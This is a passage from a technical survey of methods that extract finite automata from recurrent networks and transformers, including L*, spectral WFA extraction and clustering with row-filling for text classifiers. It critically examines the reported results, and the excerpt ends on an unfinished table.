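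We can trace this on the three-state DFA from the first section, which accepts a review if its score in the negation example is above zero. Let the alphabet be "not", "good", "bad" and "the". L* starts with the empty prefix and the empty continuation. The three-state DFA rejects the empty text and accepts "good", so it must have at least two states. It rejects the other one-word texts, just as it rejects the empty text. After checking what each word does in both states, L* proposes a two-state DFA, which accepts "not good".

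The answer to the equivalence query is that "not good" is a counterexample. L* now adds "good" as a second column:

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by "good" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | reject | accept |
| "good" | accept | accept |
| "not" | reject | reject |

The row for "not" is new, so "not" gets its own state. L* then checks where each of the four words leads from each of the three states. For example, "not the" has the same row as "not", so "the" leaves that state unchanged. The next proposal is the correct DFA. The process takes 23 membership queries and two equivalence queries in total.

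If the teacher answers every question correctly, L* finds the smallest DFA for any regular language in time polynomial in the DFA's number of states. But its table needs a row for every combination of state and symbol, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, even this small example would need about 300,000 cells. Wang and colleagues noted in 2018 that the approach doesn't scale to large alphabets.

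### How Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav check a proposed automaton

We can answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string, but we can't answer an equivalence query this way because we would have to run the network on every string. We could test random strings instead, but finding a difference may take very long if the proposed DFA is nearly right.

Weiss and colleagues instead approximate the network in two ways, with the DFA from L* and with a partition of the hidden states into cells. If both approximations are correct, they must agree. The method therefore follows the same symbols through both in parallel and uses the network to resolve any disagreement.

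The partition starts as a single cell that contains every hidden state. Suppose L* has proposed the correct three-state DFA for the negation example, and the search reads "not". The DFA moves to a different state while the partition stays in its only cell, so one cell now corresponds to two states of the DFA. Because L* always proposes a DFA without redundant states, some continuation must tell these two apart, and here "good" does. The algorithm therefore runs the network on "good" and on "not good", with two possible results:

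- If the network disagrees with the DFA on either text, the DFA is wrong, and L* receives that text as a counterexample.
- If the network agrees with the DFA on both, it really does treat the two prefixes differently. The cell is then too coarse, and the algorithm splits it.

To split a cell, the algorithm trains a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with as wide a margin as possible. The boundary, which can be curved, separates one hidden state from those it conflicts with. Each split adds only one cell, so the partition stays small even if the network has hundreds of units. The first split is an exception and cuts along several units at once (ten in the experiments), because otherwise the search might stop too early at a very small DFA. The user also supplies one string that the network accepts and one that it rejects.

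After a split, the exploration starts again. It ends when the DFA and the partition agree completely or when time runs out, in which case the algorithm returns the latest DFA from L*. The time limit is necessary because for some networks the process takes very long and produces automata with more than 30,000 states.

With this design, every counterexample is real because the network has been run on it. Every state of the final DFA is required by actual outputs of the network, so a large DFA can't be an accident of a badly chosen partition. But the design doesn't guarantee that the DFA is equivalent to the network, because the DFA and the partition can agree with each other while both are wrong. This happened at least once, when the algorithm accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a language that needs five states. Weiss and colleagues suggest a larger first split in such cases.

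### What they extracted

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with two layers of 50 to 500 units until they made no mistakes on the training strings. On the Tomita grammars, their method extracted the correct DFA from all seven GRU networks in under two seconds each. They then trained 54 networks on random languages with three or five symbols and DFAs of five or ten states. With a limit of 30 seconds per network, 36 of the extractions produced a DFA for exactly the language the network was meant to learn. Many of the others ran out of time, but their DFAs still agreed with the networks on over 99% of sampled strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols.

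Next they tried balanced parentheses with the letters a to z scattered among them. No DFA can recognise this language, since it would have to count to any depth. The DFAs from L* handled one more level of nesting after almost every counterexample. After 400 seconds, these DFAs reached a depth of eight and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. When random strings answered the equivalence queries, the DFAs reached depths of only two and three, with 87.12% agreement for the GRU and 94.19% for the LSTM. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that only roughly resembled the language to a depth of three.

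The extraction from the GRU also turned up an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although it had classified its more than 44,000 training strings correctly. The researchers called similar mistakes "annoyingly frequent". They also trained an LSTM on simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their method took 1.6 seconds to find that this network accepts "25.net", which has no "@". It also found "5x.nem" and "2hs.net". Random sampling found no mistakes in 400 seconds.

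The extraction failed to explain the email network. After about three minutes, L* produced a DFA with 134 states, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to guessing. L* couldn't complete another DFA in the time left. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour is too complicated for any small DFA. The method therefore works best on networks that have learned a simple language correctly, though it is still good at finding faults in other networks.

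Sometimes the automaton grows very large and still agrees well with the network. A GRU trained on simple lists in the JSON data format, with an alphabet of eight symbols, also had perfect scores on its training and test strings. After 400 seconds, the extraction returned a DFA with 441 states, which agreed with the network on every sampled string. The intended rule needs only a few states, but the network also accepted strings such as "[S,", which has no closing bracket. L* has to represent every such deviation from the rule exactly, so it works poorly on a network that has learned a simple rule plus many small exceptions.

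### Adding weights

When the outputs are numbers, two prefixes hardly ever have exactly the same row, because a network's probabilities nearly always differ a little. An algorithm can treat numbers as equal if they differ by no more than some tolerance, but the states can then depend on how it groups the prefixes. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, 0.50 counts as equal to 0.54 and 0.54 to 0.58, but 0.50 and 0.58 count as different, so three prefixes with these values could end up in one state or two.

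*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to language models. In the resulting automata, each symbol leads from a state to exactly one next state, as in a DFA, and each transition also has a probability. Okudono and colleagues (2020) extract general WFAs. To answer equivalence queries, they fit a regression that predicts the WFA's running vector from the network's hidden state, then use it to search for strings on which the network and the WFA disagree. *An L* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (2024) presents another weighted version of L*.

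We can also choose the states and the weights separately. In *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata*, Suresh, Roark and colleagues (2021) assume that the states and arrows are already fixed, for example with one state for each combination of the last few words. They then look for the weights that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the network, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the basic case, we can find these weights by sampling texts from the network, running them through the automaton, and, for each state, averaging the network's next-word probabilities over all the times the automaton is in that state.

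This gives the best weights for the chosen states, but it can't fix a bad choice of states. If Start and Pending shared a state in the negation example, the optimal weights would be an average of the two. Suresh and colleagues mainly want compact, fast models, for phone keyboards for example, and a good average may be enough for that.

### The spectral method

Ayache and colleagues calculate a WFA directly from a table of the network's outputs. The table is like the one in L*, with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns, except that its entries are numbers. If f(w) is the network's output on the string w, the entry for prefix u and continuation v is

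H(u, v) = f(uv)

The infinite table for all prefixes and continuations is called the Hankel matrix. The method relies on a theorem from the 1970s that some WFA computes f exactly if and only if this matrix has finite rank. The rank is the largest number of rows we can choose so that none is a sum of multiples of the others. It equals the smallest number of states such a WFA can have.

In the negation example, all prefixes that lead to the same state have the same row, so there are only four different rows. Part of the matrix looks like this:

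| Prefix (state) | Followed by nothing | "good" | "bad" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty (Start) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| "not" (Pending) | −0.2 | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| "good" (Positive) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| "bad" (Negative) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

For every continuation, the entry in the row for Start is exactly the average of the entries in the rows for Positive and Negative. The rank is therefore three, and a WFA can compute the same scores as the original without a Start state. It begins with a weight of ½ on Positive and ½ on Negative, whose scores cancel out until the first "not", "good" or "bad". This WFA therefore represents "no opinion yet" as an equal mixture of two opposite opinions.

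To build a WFA from a network, Ayache and colleagues choose a finite set of prefixes and a finite set of continuations, and run the network on all combinations to fill a block H. For each symbol σ, they fill another block, H_σ, with the outputs for prefix, σ and continuation together. Then they factor H into a tall matrix P and a wide matrix S, with H ≈ P · S, where the number of columns of P is the number of states. The WFA follows from

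start = h_row · S⁺,  M_σ = P⁺ · H_σ · S⁺,  end = P⁺ · h_col

Here h_row is the row of the empty prefix, h_col is the column of the empty continuation, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which serves as an inverse for matrices that aren't square. The WFA computes f exactly if the full Hankel matrix has finite rank, the block has the same rank, and the set of prefixes contains every prefix of its members.

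A real network's matrix rarely has a conveniently small rank, so Ayache and colleagues approximate it with a truncated singular value decomposition. This splits the block into a sum of simple patterns, each with a singular value that measures its size, and keeps only the r largest. For the block above, the singular values are about 2.84, 1.42, 0.34 and 0. If we keep three, we get the exact scores. If we drop the 0.34 as well, we get a WFA with two states and these scores:

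| Text | Exact score | Score with two states |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1.00 |
| "bad" | −1 | −1.01 |
| "not good" | −1 | −0.51 |
| "not bad" | 1 | 0.51 |
| "not not good" | −1 | 0.24 |

The two-state automaton still reverses "good" and "bad", but at half strength, and it reverses them again at the second "not". A small error in the block has changed the rule for double negation. Truncation keeps the numerically largest patterns in the chosen block, which aren't always the ones that matter for a longer text.

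The method treats the network as a black box. Ayache and colleagues built their sets from random strings, adding all prefixes and endings of each string, so they needed no training data. But the method takes many queries. With 800 prefixes, 800 continuations and 18 symbols, the blocks have about 12 million entries, though many refer to the same strings.

### How close the spectral automata came

Ayache and colleagues ran experiments on 48 synthetic problems from the PAutomaC competition and two real datasets. Automata and hidden Markov models with 6 to 73 states had generated the synthetic strings, which used alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. The real datasets were English verbs spelled out letter by letter (33 symbols) and the fuel consumption of trucks (18 symbols). For each problem, the researchers trained a GRU network to predict the next symbol and extracted WFAs with up to 100 states from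 it.

Their main measure is the network's perplexity divided by the WFA's, so a ratio of 1 means the WFA is as good as the network. On the competition's test strings, the ratio was above 0.93 for all but two of the synthetic problems, numbers 9 and 18, where it was 0.37 and 0.75. On strings that the network itself generated, two more problems had low ratios, 0.80 and 0.82, which means the WFA's perplexity was over 20% higher than the network's.

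They also measured whether the two models rank the next symbols alike. For each prefix, the score takes the WFA's five likeliest next symbols, adds up the network's probabilities for them (with less weight for lower ranks), and divides the sum by the best possible one. The published results for the test strings cover 47 of the 48 problems:

| Ranking score | Number of problems |
|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 28 |
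| 0.8 to 0.9 | 7 |
| below 0.8 | 12 |

The lowest score was 0.44. The scores are somewhat inflated because the number of states and the block size were chosen for each problem to give the best results on the same strings.

A good perplexity ratio doesn't guarantee a good ranking. On problem 21 the ratio was 1.05, slightly better than the network's own, but the ranking score was only 0.54. I think this is because perplexity weights every string by its probability, while the ranking score counts every prefix equally. A WFA can be badly wrong about many unlikely strings with little effect on its perplexity. The negative values fit this explanation. On problem 21, the WFA with the best perplexity gave negative values to 37% of the test strings, nearly as many as the larger automata did on the truck data. The ranking score is more relevant for someone who wants to know how the network handles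 an unusual sentence.

More states usually helped, but with diminishing returns. On the problems that Ayache and colleagues examined in detail, about 25 states gave nearly the best perplexity. On the English verbs, increasing the numbers of prefixes and continuations from 400 to 800 clearly improved the ranking.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly extends these ideas to other types of automata and inputs. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025), which studies networks that compute parity, uses the simplest method. It makes each distinct hidden state a state of the DFA, without grouping them into cells or clusters. The DFA is exact once no new hidden states appear, but this requires a network in which different strings lead to exactly the same hidden state.

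*Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) deals with very large or infinite alphabets, such as sensor measurements. Its automata resemble DFAs but can read vectors of real numbers, so each arrow doesn't have to stand for a single symbol. The paper compares its algorithm with earlier extraction methods on the Tomita grammars.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* changes the design and training of the recurrent network, rather than the extraction method, so that clustering the network's hidden states gives an accurate transducer. A transducer is an automaton that writes an output string while it reads. This approach makes sense if the automaton is the goal, but it doesn't help explain a network that someone else has already trained.

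In 2021, Barbot and colleagues extracted context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures, such as balanced parentheses, of any depth. They did this by learning tree automata, which read tree diagrams instead of sequences. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) also applies tree-automata learning to networks that accept or reject strings.

### What the methods need and what they guarantee

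The table compares the three main approaches. The column on L* describes the version of Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav.

| | Cells or clusters | L* with a refined partition | Spectral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to hidden states | Yes | Yes, for the equivalence queries | No |
| Data | Sample strings to cluster hidden states or to choose q | One accepted and one rejected string | None |
| Queries to the network | One step for each state and symbol, or recorded runs on the sample | Yes-or-no answers on strings the algorithm chooses | A number for every entry of the blocks |
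| What the user sets | q or K | Time limit and size of the first split | Prefixes, continuations and number of states |
| Result | DFA | DFA without redundant states | WFA |
| Guarantee | None about agreement with the network | Counterexamples are real, and the network's outputs justify every state | Exact if the Hankel matrix has finite rank and the block captures it |

A DFA can agree with a network on thousands of strings and still differ from it on others. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It classified all 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. After 9.5 seconds, L* produced a DFA for exactly this rule, so the DFA and the network agreed on all 22,000 strings. After another 85 seconds, the search through the hidden states found that the network also accepts "aca11", which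 the DFA rejects.

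## What happens when the automaton has to read natural language?

The alphabets in these experiments had a few dozen symbols at most. Text contains thousands of different words, and the automaton needs a transition matrix for each. In *Decision-Guided Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2021) tried a weighted version of L* on two collections of text but abandoned it because it doesn't scale to vocabularies that large. They used clustering instead, and Wei and colleagues developed their approach further.

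Both groups used the same two collections. QC contains news headlines in seven categories, such as sport, health and business, with about 20,000 for training and 8,000 for testing. Toxic contains 50,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, half of them toxic, with a fifth reserved for testing. Wei and colleagues trained a separate LSTM on each collection, and these classified 81% of the test headlines and 90% of the test comments correctly.

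### Most rows of the matrices are empty

Wei and colleagues cluster the LSTM's outputs on the training texts into abstract states and then count transitions. If the word σ took the network from state i to state j T_σ[i, j] times, its transition matrix has the entries

E_σ[i, j] = T_σ[i, j] / Σ_k T_σ[i, k]

If the word never occurs while the network is in state i, this is zero divided by zero, and the data don't show where the word leads. Wei and colleagues call this a missing row.

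Missing rows are unusual with a small alphabet, but in text they are the normal case. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. In a text of N words with a vocabulary of m, the i-th most frequent word therefore occurs about N/(i · ln m) times. For the word in the middle of the ranking, i is m/2, which gives

2N / (m · ln m)

The QC data have N = 205,927 and m = 20,317, so the median word by frequency occurs about twice. With 40 abstract states, that word's matrix has 40 rows, and two occurrences can fill at most two of them.

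A simple count leads to the same conclusion without Zipf's law. The 20,317 matrices have 812,680 rows in total, and each of the 205,927 word occurrences can fill at most one row, so at least 74% of the rows must be empty.

### Filling the missing rows

The simplest option, null filling, leaves the zeros in place. If all the weight of the running vector is on a state with a missing row, the next vector is zero and stays zero for the rest of the text, so every label gets a probability of 0.

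Uniform filling preserves the weight but spreads it evenly, giving each of the n states 1/n regardless of the word or what came before it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had used this method for artificial languages, where missing rows are rare.

Zhang and colleagues fill a missing row by copying the row of the word with the closest word vector, chosen from the words that the data contain in that state. This makes sense for "great" and "good". But opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have close vectors too, because they occur in similar sentences, so a word can get the row of its opposite. Filling with synonyms is also slow. The whole procedure took 256 seconds on QC, compared with 8 seconds for uniform filling.

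Wei and colleagues borrow from the same word in other states, which they call empirical filling. It rests on two observations, that states with similar outputs tend to respond to words in similar ways and that many words leave the state unchanged. The missing row becomes

E_σ[i, j] = β · ( Σ_k e^(−M[i,k]) T_σ[k, j] ) / ( Σ_l Σ_k e^(−M[i,k]) T_σ[k, l] ) + (1 − β) · δ_ij

Here M[i, k] is the distance between the average outputs of states i and k, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. With weight β, the automaton follows the word's transitions from other states, and with weight 1 − β it stays in its current state. They used β = 0.3.

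In the paper's worked example with three states, a word appears four times in state 1, with counts (1, 3, 0), and twice in state 2, with counts (1, 1, 0), but never in state 3. State 1 is closer to state 3 than state 2 is, so its counts get twice the weight. The weighted sum is (3, 7, 0), and dividing by the total gives (0.3, 0.7, 0). With β = 0.5, the missing row for state 3 becomes (0.15, 0.35, 0.5).

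The formula favors similar states less strongly than it appears to. Two probability distributions are never more than √2 apart, so the factor e^(−M) lies between 0.24 and 1. Even the most different state possible counts about a quarter as much as one with identical outputs. Because the formula adds up counts, a distant state in which the word is common can easily outweigh a close one in which it is rare.

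The negation example shows what this can do. Suppose the training texts never contain "good" in the state Pending, so that this row is missing:

| Filling | Weights from Pending on "good" (Start, Pending, Positive, Negative) | Score of "not good" |
|---|---|---|
| Null | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | −0.05 |
| Empirical, β = 0.3 | 0, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | +0.16 |
| Correct row | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1 |

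Empirical filling gets the sign wrong because "good" leads to Positive from every other state. It works well for words that have the same effect everywhere, but we hardly need states for those words. A word whose effect depends on the context needs enough examples in each context.

### Context loss

Filling also can't help if a state combines prefixes that the network treats differently. Like the coarse cells of Omlin and Giles, three k-means clusters could merge Start and Pending in the negation example, and "not" would then lead from the merged state back to itself. Suppose 90% of the occurrences of "good" in this state have no "not" before them. The row for "good" then has 0.9 for Positive and 0.1 for Negative, which gives a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. Since "not" doesn't change the state, "not good" also scores +0.8 instead of −1. None of the filling methods changes this row, because it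 isn't missing, and more text would only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise.

Zhang and colleagues give a real example of such a mixed row, for a headline that begins "recipes for health". Before the automaton reads "health", 0.89 of its weight is on a state where US news and business are the most common labels. Reading "health" from that state leads with weight 0.42 to a state where 94% of outputs are labeled health, and with weight 0.56 to one where only 25% are. For any given headline, the LSTM's next state belongs to just one cluster, but which one depends on information in the prefix that the automaton's state no longer contains.

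More states would separate more prefixes but also leave more rows empty. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of clusters from 10 to 50, null and uniform filling got steadily worse, though empirical filling remained better than both.

Zhang and colleagues choose the number of clusters by counting the different patterns in the network's outputs. A pattern consists of the k most likely labels and which of t equal intervals each label's probability falls into. For QC they used k = 2 and t = 1, so a pattern is the most likely label followed by the second most likely. Seven labels allow 7 · 6 = 42 such pairs, which matches the 42 states in their automaton.

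They also tried to restore some context by pairing each state with the previous one. In the merged version of the negation example, this helps after "good but not", because the pair "Positive, then merged" can arise only if the last word was "not". But one more neutral word, as in "good but not very", gives the pair "merged, then merged", which loses the negation again.

They tested this on ten datasets, with alphabets of 4 to 60 symbols, from SPiCe, a competition in predicting the next symbol. The table shows how often, on average, the automaton and the network predicted the same symbol. It also shows the effect of clustering outputs, as Wei and colleagues do, instead of hidden states.

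| Clusters formed from | Single states | Pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 75% | 83% |
| Outputs | 62% | 78% |

Clustering by output can't separate two hidden states that give the same output now but different outputs after the next symbol. On one synthetic language, agreement was 95% with hidden states but only 57% with outputs. The gap was much smaller on the text collections, with 77% against 75% on QC and 86% against 83% on Toxic. Perhaps the topic of a headline doesn't depend much on word order. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two options across all their datasets, but their test didn't pair the results by dataset, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

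Wei and colleagues address context loss by changing every transition matrix to

Ê_σ = α · I + (1 − α) · E_σ

where I is the identity matrix. With weight α, which they call the static probability, the automaton now stays in its old state whatever the word is. Let Z_j be the distribution over states to which the original matrix would lead at word j. At a later word i, its share of the running vector is (1 − α) · α^(i−j). With α = 0.4, the value for QC, the current word contributes 60%, the previous one 24% and the one before that 9.6%.

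This change carries earlier results forward for a few words, but it doesn't separate prefixes that share a state. In the merged automaton, "not good" still scores at least +0.4. In the intact four-state automaton, the change weakens a correct result, moving the score of "not good" from −1 to −0.17.

### More transitions from altered texts

In the last part of the method, Wei and colleagues add altered copies of every training text. They replace each word with probability 0.4 by one of its five nearest neighbours among the word vectors. They then replace each remaining word with probability 0.2 by a placeholder for unknown words. On average, 48% of the words stay unchanged.

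The altered texts may be strange, but the LSTM processes them, so the new counts describe its actual behaviour. This also gives the placeholder a transition matrix, which the automaton can use for words missing from the training data.

*Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022), an earlier version of the work, used a different rule. It replaced the i-th most frequent word with probability 1/(i + 1), which is one half for the most common word and almost zero for rare ones. Both versions report exactly the same agreement with the LSTMs, so it isn't clear which rule produced the results.

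### How well the automata agree with the LSTMs

The table gives each automaton's fidelity, measured by its agreement with the LSTM's labels on the test texts. The automata had 40 clusters for QC and 20 for Toxic.

| Method | QC | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Null filling | 26% | 57% |
| Uniform filling | 60% | 86% |
| Empirical filling | 80% | 91% |
| Empirical filling and static probability | 82% | 92% |
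| Empirical filling, static probability and altered texts | 84% | 94% |
| Uniform filling, static probability and altered texts | 76% | 91% |

Missing rows matter a great deal, since changing only how they are filled raises agreement on QC from 26% to 80%. The full method gains 24 percentage points on QC and 8 on Toxic over plain uniform filling. (The paper's text gives 22 for QC, but its tables show 60% and 84%.) Uniform filling also benefits from the other two steps, as the last row shows. When both use those steps, empirical filling beats uniform filling by only 8 points on QC and 3 on Toxic.

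On QC, the static probability raised the agreement on labels by two points but moved the output probabilities further from the LSTM's. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, a measure of the distance between distributions, grew from 0.10 to 0.13. The weaker score for "not good" in the four-state automaton is an example of this effect.

Zhang and colleagues reached at most 77% on QC and 86% on Toxic. They trained their own LSTMs, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the later results.

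The automaton and the LSTM agree on 84% of the 8,000 test headlines, so they label about 1,280 differently. The LSTM misclassifies about 1,520. Someone might use the automaton to find out why the LSTM makes these mistakes. If the disagreements all fall on headlines that the LSTM gets wrong, the automaton reproduces only about 240 of the mistakes. If they all fall on headlines that the LSTM gets right, the automaton reproduces every mistake but adds about 1,280 of its own. We can't tell from the agreement rate which case is closer to the truth. And even if a search proves that the automaton never breaks some rule, the LSTM could still break it on up to 16% of headlines like these.

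Wei and colleagues compared their automaton with other ways of filling rows, but they did not also compare it with a linear word model, which gives each word a fixed score for every label and adds up the scores. Such a model has no states and ignores word order. If it also agreed with the LSTM on about 84% of the headlines, the automaton's 40 states would contribute almost nothing to the agreement.

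### Influence scores

Nobody can read the finished automaton directly. It has one 40 × 40 matrix for each of 20,317 words, which makes more than 32 million weights. Wei and colleagues therefore summarise each matrix by an influence score, which measures how much the word changes the output on average:

IS(σ) = Σ_i u(i) · Σ_j E_σ[i, j] · ( ρ(j) − ρ(i) )

In this formula, ρ(i) is the average output in state i and u(i) is how often the network is in that state. Since ρ contains a probability for every label, each word gets a score for every label. These are some of the ten highest-scoring words for four of the categories:

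| Category | Words |
|---|---|
| Sport | players, lockout, basketball, coach, djokovic |
| Business | stocks, dollar, mortgage, rosneft, sec |
| Health | disease, crackers, cancer, exercise, obesity |
| Science and technology | playstation, icloud, software, gmail, climate |

The lists make sense, and Wei and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scores identify the words the network relies on. "Apple" scores high for both business and technology, as one would hope, and "happy" scores about the same for every category.

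The more surprising entries may be the most useful because they suggest tests. "Lockout" is the second-highest word for sport, so we could give the LSTM a headline about a factory lockout and see whether the LSTM misclassifies it. We could do the same with "crackers", the second-highest word for health.

But the influence score averages over states, so it removes what the automaton adds to a list of words, which is how each word's effect depends on the state. In the negation example, suppose the classifier spends 60% of its time in Start, 10% in Pending, 20% in Positive and 10% in Negative. The table shows how much each word changes the score in each state, and the average weighted by these percentages.

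| Word | Start (0.6) | Pending (0.1) | Positive (0.2) | Negative (0.1) | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +1 | −0.8 | 0 | +2 | +0.72 |
| "bad" | −1 | +1.2 | −2 | 0 | −0.88 |
| "not" | −0.2 | 0 | −1.2 | +0.8 | −0.28 |

"Good" gets +0.72, which no longer shows that "not" reverses its effect. "Not" looks like a mildly negative word. Adding these scores gives +0.44 for "not good" and −1.16 for "not bad", both with the wrong sign.

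A linear word model with the influence scores as its weights would produce the same lists, so the lists can't show that the LSTM does anything more complicated. A linear model trained on the headlines would probably produce similar lists, since words such as "basketball" and "mortgage" occur mostly in one category. Wei and colleagues did not make this comparison. Until someone does, the lists are evidence that the LSTM uses topical words, but not evidence of how it combines them.

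The scores for rare words are also less reliable than they look. The weight u(i) is how often a state occurs overall, regardless of how often the word occurs in that state. For a word that occurs twice, at least 38 of the 40 rows in the sum therefore come from the filling formula rather than the LSTM. Filled rows also keep at least 70% of their weight on the old state (with β = 0.3), which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero.

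The matrices contain the information that the average removes. We could keep one score for each word and state, leave out the filled rows, and search for words whose effect changes sign from one state to another. In the negation example, this search would find "good" and "bad" in the Pending state. On QC, it could examine at most a quarter of the rows.

### Do the word substitutions keep the meaning?

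Wei and colleagues also use whole matrices to compare words. They flatten each word's matrix into one long vector and measure the distance between the vectors. A small distance means that the two words change the automaton's state in nearly the same way. They compare this distance with the distance between the same two words in GloVe, a standard set of word vectors in which words are close if they occur in similar contexts.

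Some words are far apart in GloVe but have similar matrices, such as "therapy" and "rice", which the automaton treats alike as words about health. Other words are close in GloVe but have different matrices, and the main example is "exercise" and "sports". The LSTM puts "exercise helps her age swimmingly" in the health category with a probability of 98.9%. When "sports" replaces "exercise", it puts the sentence in the sport category with a probability of 92.7%.

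Wei and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the LSTM because the two sentences have nearly the same meaning. That seems too strict, since the LSTM's task is to sort headlines by topic, and a headline that begins with "sports" is more likely to belong in the sports section. A linear word model would make the same switch.

They then used such pairs to attack the LSTMs. In each test text, they replaced the one or two words with the largest influence scores and counted how often this misled the LSTM. For the first row of the table, they chose replacements using GloVe alone. For the other rows, they also required the replacement's matrix to differ sufficiently from the original word's, and they limited the GloVe distance between the two words.

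| Choice of replacement | QC, one word | QC, two words | Toxic, one word | Toxic, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe only | 17% | 22% | 6% | 11% |
| Different matrix, strict GloVe limit | 34% | 46% | 11% | 23% |
| Different matrix, looser GloVe limit | 44% | 59% | 15% | 25% |

This is better evidence than the lists because it tests the LSTM itself. Words with different matrices in the automaton more often change the LSTM's label, so the matrices capture something about its behaviour.

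The attacks reveal mistakes only if the replacements keep the meaning, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. The supposed synonyms include "yemen" and "usa", "wall" and "behind", and "diana" and "williams". The words in each pair may occur in similar contexts, but swapping them changes what a headline is about. A classifier may be right to change its label when the headline is about a different country.

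Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the looser limit allows larger changes in meaning and some grammatical errors. They maintain that the texts' labels should stay the same, but they don't report having anyone check. Part of the rise from 34% to 44% may therefore come from replacements that change the correct label. A comparison with words chosen by a linear model would again help, since any method that picks words with different associations should do better than GloVe alone.

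A further experiment used the matrices in place of GloVe vectors as the starting word vectors for new LSTMs, which learned faster. But the matrices came from an LSTM that had already learned the same task from the same labels, so the comparison with GloVe was unfair.

### Turning language models into automata

Suresh and colleagues' method finds the best weights for a fixed set of states and arrows. They applied it to an LSTM language model with two layers of 1,024 units, which they had trained on 132 million words of broadcast news with a vocabulary of about 32,000.

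The automaton's states and arrows came from a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. Each state stands for the last two words, the last word, or no context. If a state has no arrow for the next word, the automaton falls back to a state with a shorter context. Researchers have long used this method to handle sparse data in word-sequence models. The structure covered two million sequences of up to three words.

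The table gives the perplexity on the same test text. Lower values are better.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 60.5 |
| Trigram automaton, weights from the LSTM | 140.8 |
| Same structure, weights from the training text | 144.4 |
| Same structure, best weights for the test text itself | 121.1 |
| Larger structure built from the test text, weights from the LSTM | 81 |

The automaton with weights from the LSTM is only slightly better than one built without the LSTM. It closes 3.6 points of the 83.9-point gap between that second automaton and the LSTM. On average, it assigns the actual next word less than half the probability that the LSTM does. Over a 20-word sentence, the difference grows to a factor of about 20 million.

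Suresh and colleagues conclude that most of the shortfall comes from the choice of states and arrows. Even when they fit the weights to the test text (fourth row), the structure can't reach a perplexity below 121.1, assuming that their algorithm finds the true optimum. Perplexity falls to 81 with a much larger structure, with 11 million sequences, that includes the word combinations in the test text (last row). Both results depend on having the test text in advance, which isn't possible in normal use.

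Negation shows the limitation. The automaton is in the state "very good" after both "was not very good" and "was very good", so it makes the same predictions about how the two sentences continue, whatever its weights are.

The results were similar on Polish parliamentary speeches, where the perplexity was 181.4 with weights from the LSTM and 185.5 without. Building the automaton's structure from texts that the LSTM had generated lowered the perplexity to 177.0. Small gains like these can be useful on a phone keyboard, but they don't make the automaton faithful enough to explain the LSTM.

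### Transformers and abstract states

Transformers add another difficulty because they can use stored information about any earlier token at every step. Unlike a recurrent network's state, a transformer's activations at the current token therefore don't determine how it will process the rest of the text.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, try to get around this by first rewriting a one-layer transformer as a recurrent network. Attention at word n averages one vector for each word so far, weighting each vector according to how well its word matches word n. We can compute this average in a single pass by keeping the total weight so far and the average so far, which together form the state of the recurrent network.

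But the weights depend on word n, so the pass can't begin until we know that word, and word n + 1 requires a new pass with different weights. Each pass is therefore a recurrent calculation for a single position. An automaton needs a network whose state after one prefix leads to its state after the next, which this calculation doesn't provide.

Agarwal and colleagues then apply the spectral method, using all strings up to some length both as prefixes and as continuations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a maximum length of two words, there are 2.5 billion such strings, and the table has more than 6 · 10^18 entries. They also propose a statistical test that uses samples from a model to decide whether its distribution is close to that of a weighted automaton. The test could be more practical, since it needs no access to the model's parameters.

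Other researchers look for automaton states in the activations. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a survey of such work, describes a 2024 method that approximates a transformer by a deterministic automaton with continuous states, then converts that automaton into an ordinary DFA. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trains small transformers on languages defined by known DFAs, then trains a classifier to predict the DFA's state from the activations. For two languages, the transformers predicted permissible symbols perfectly, and the states were clearly separate in the activations. For a third, the best accuracy was 98.3% and the states were mixed together, so near-perfect predictions don't guarantee that the network keeps the states separate.

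In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested the clustering approach in a setting where the true transitions between hidden states were known. He generated sequences of six symbols from hidden Markov models with four states, trained two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol, and grouped their activations into four clusters. He then compared the transitions between clusters with the true ones. Each symbol is a strong clue to the hidden state in the easy condition and almost no clue in the hard one. The table shows the average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true transitions, where 0 is a perfect match.

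| Condition | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled states |
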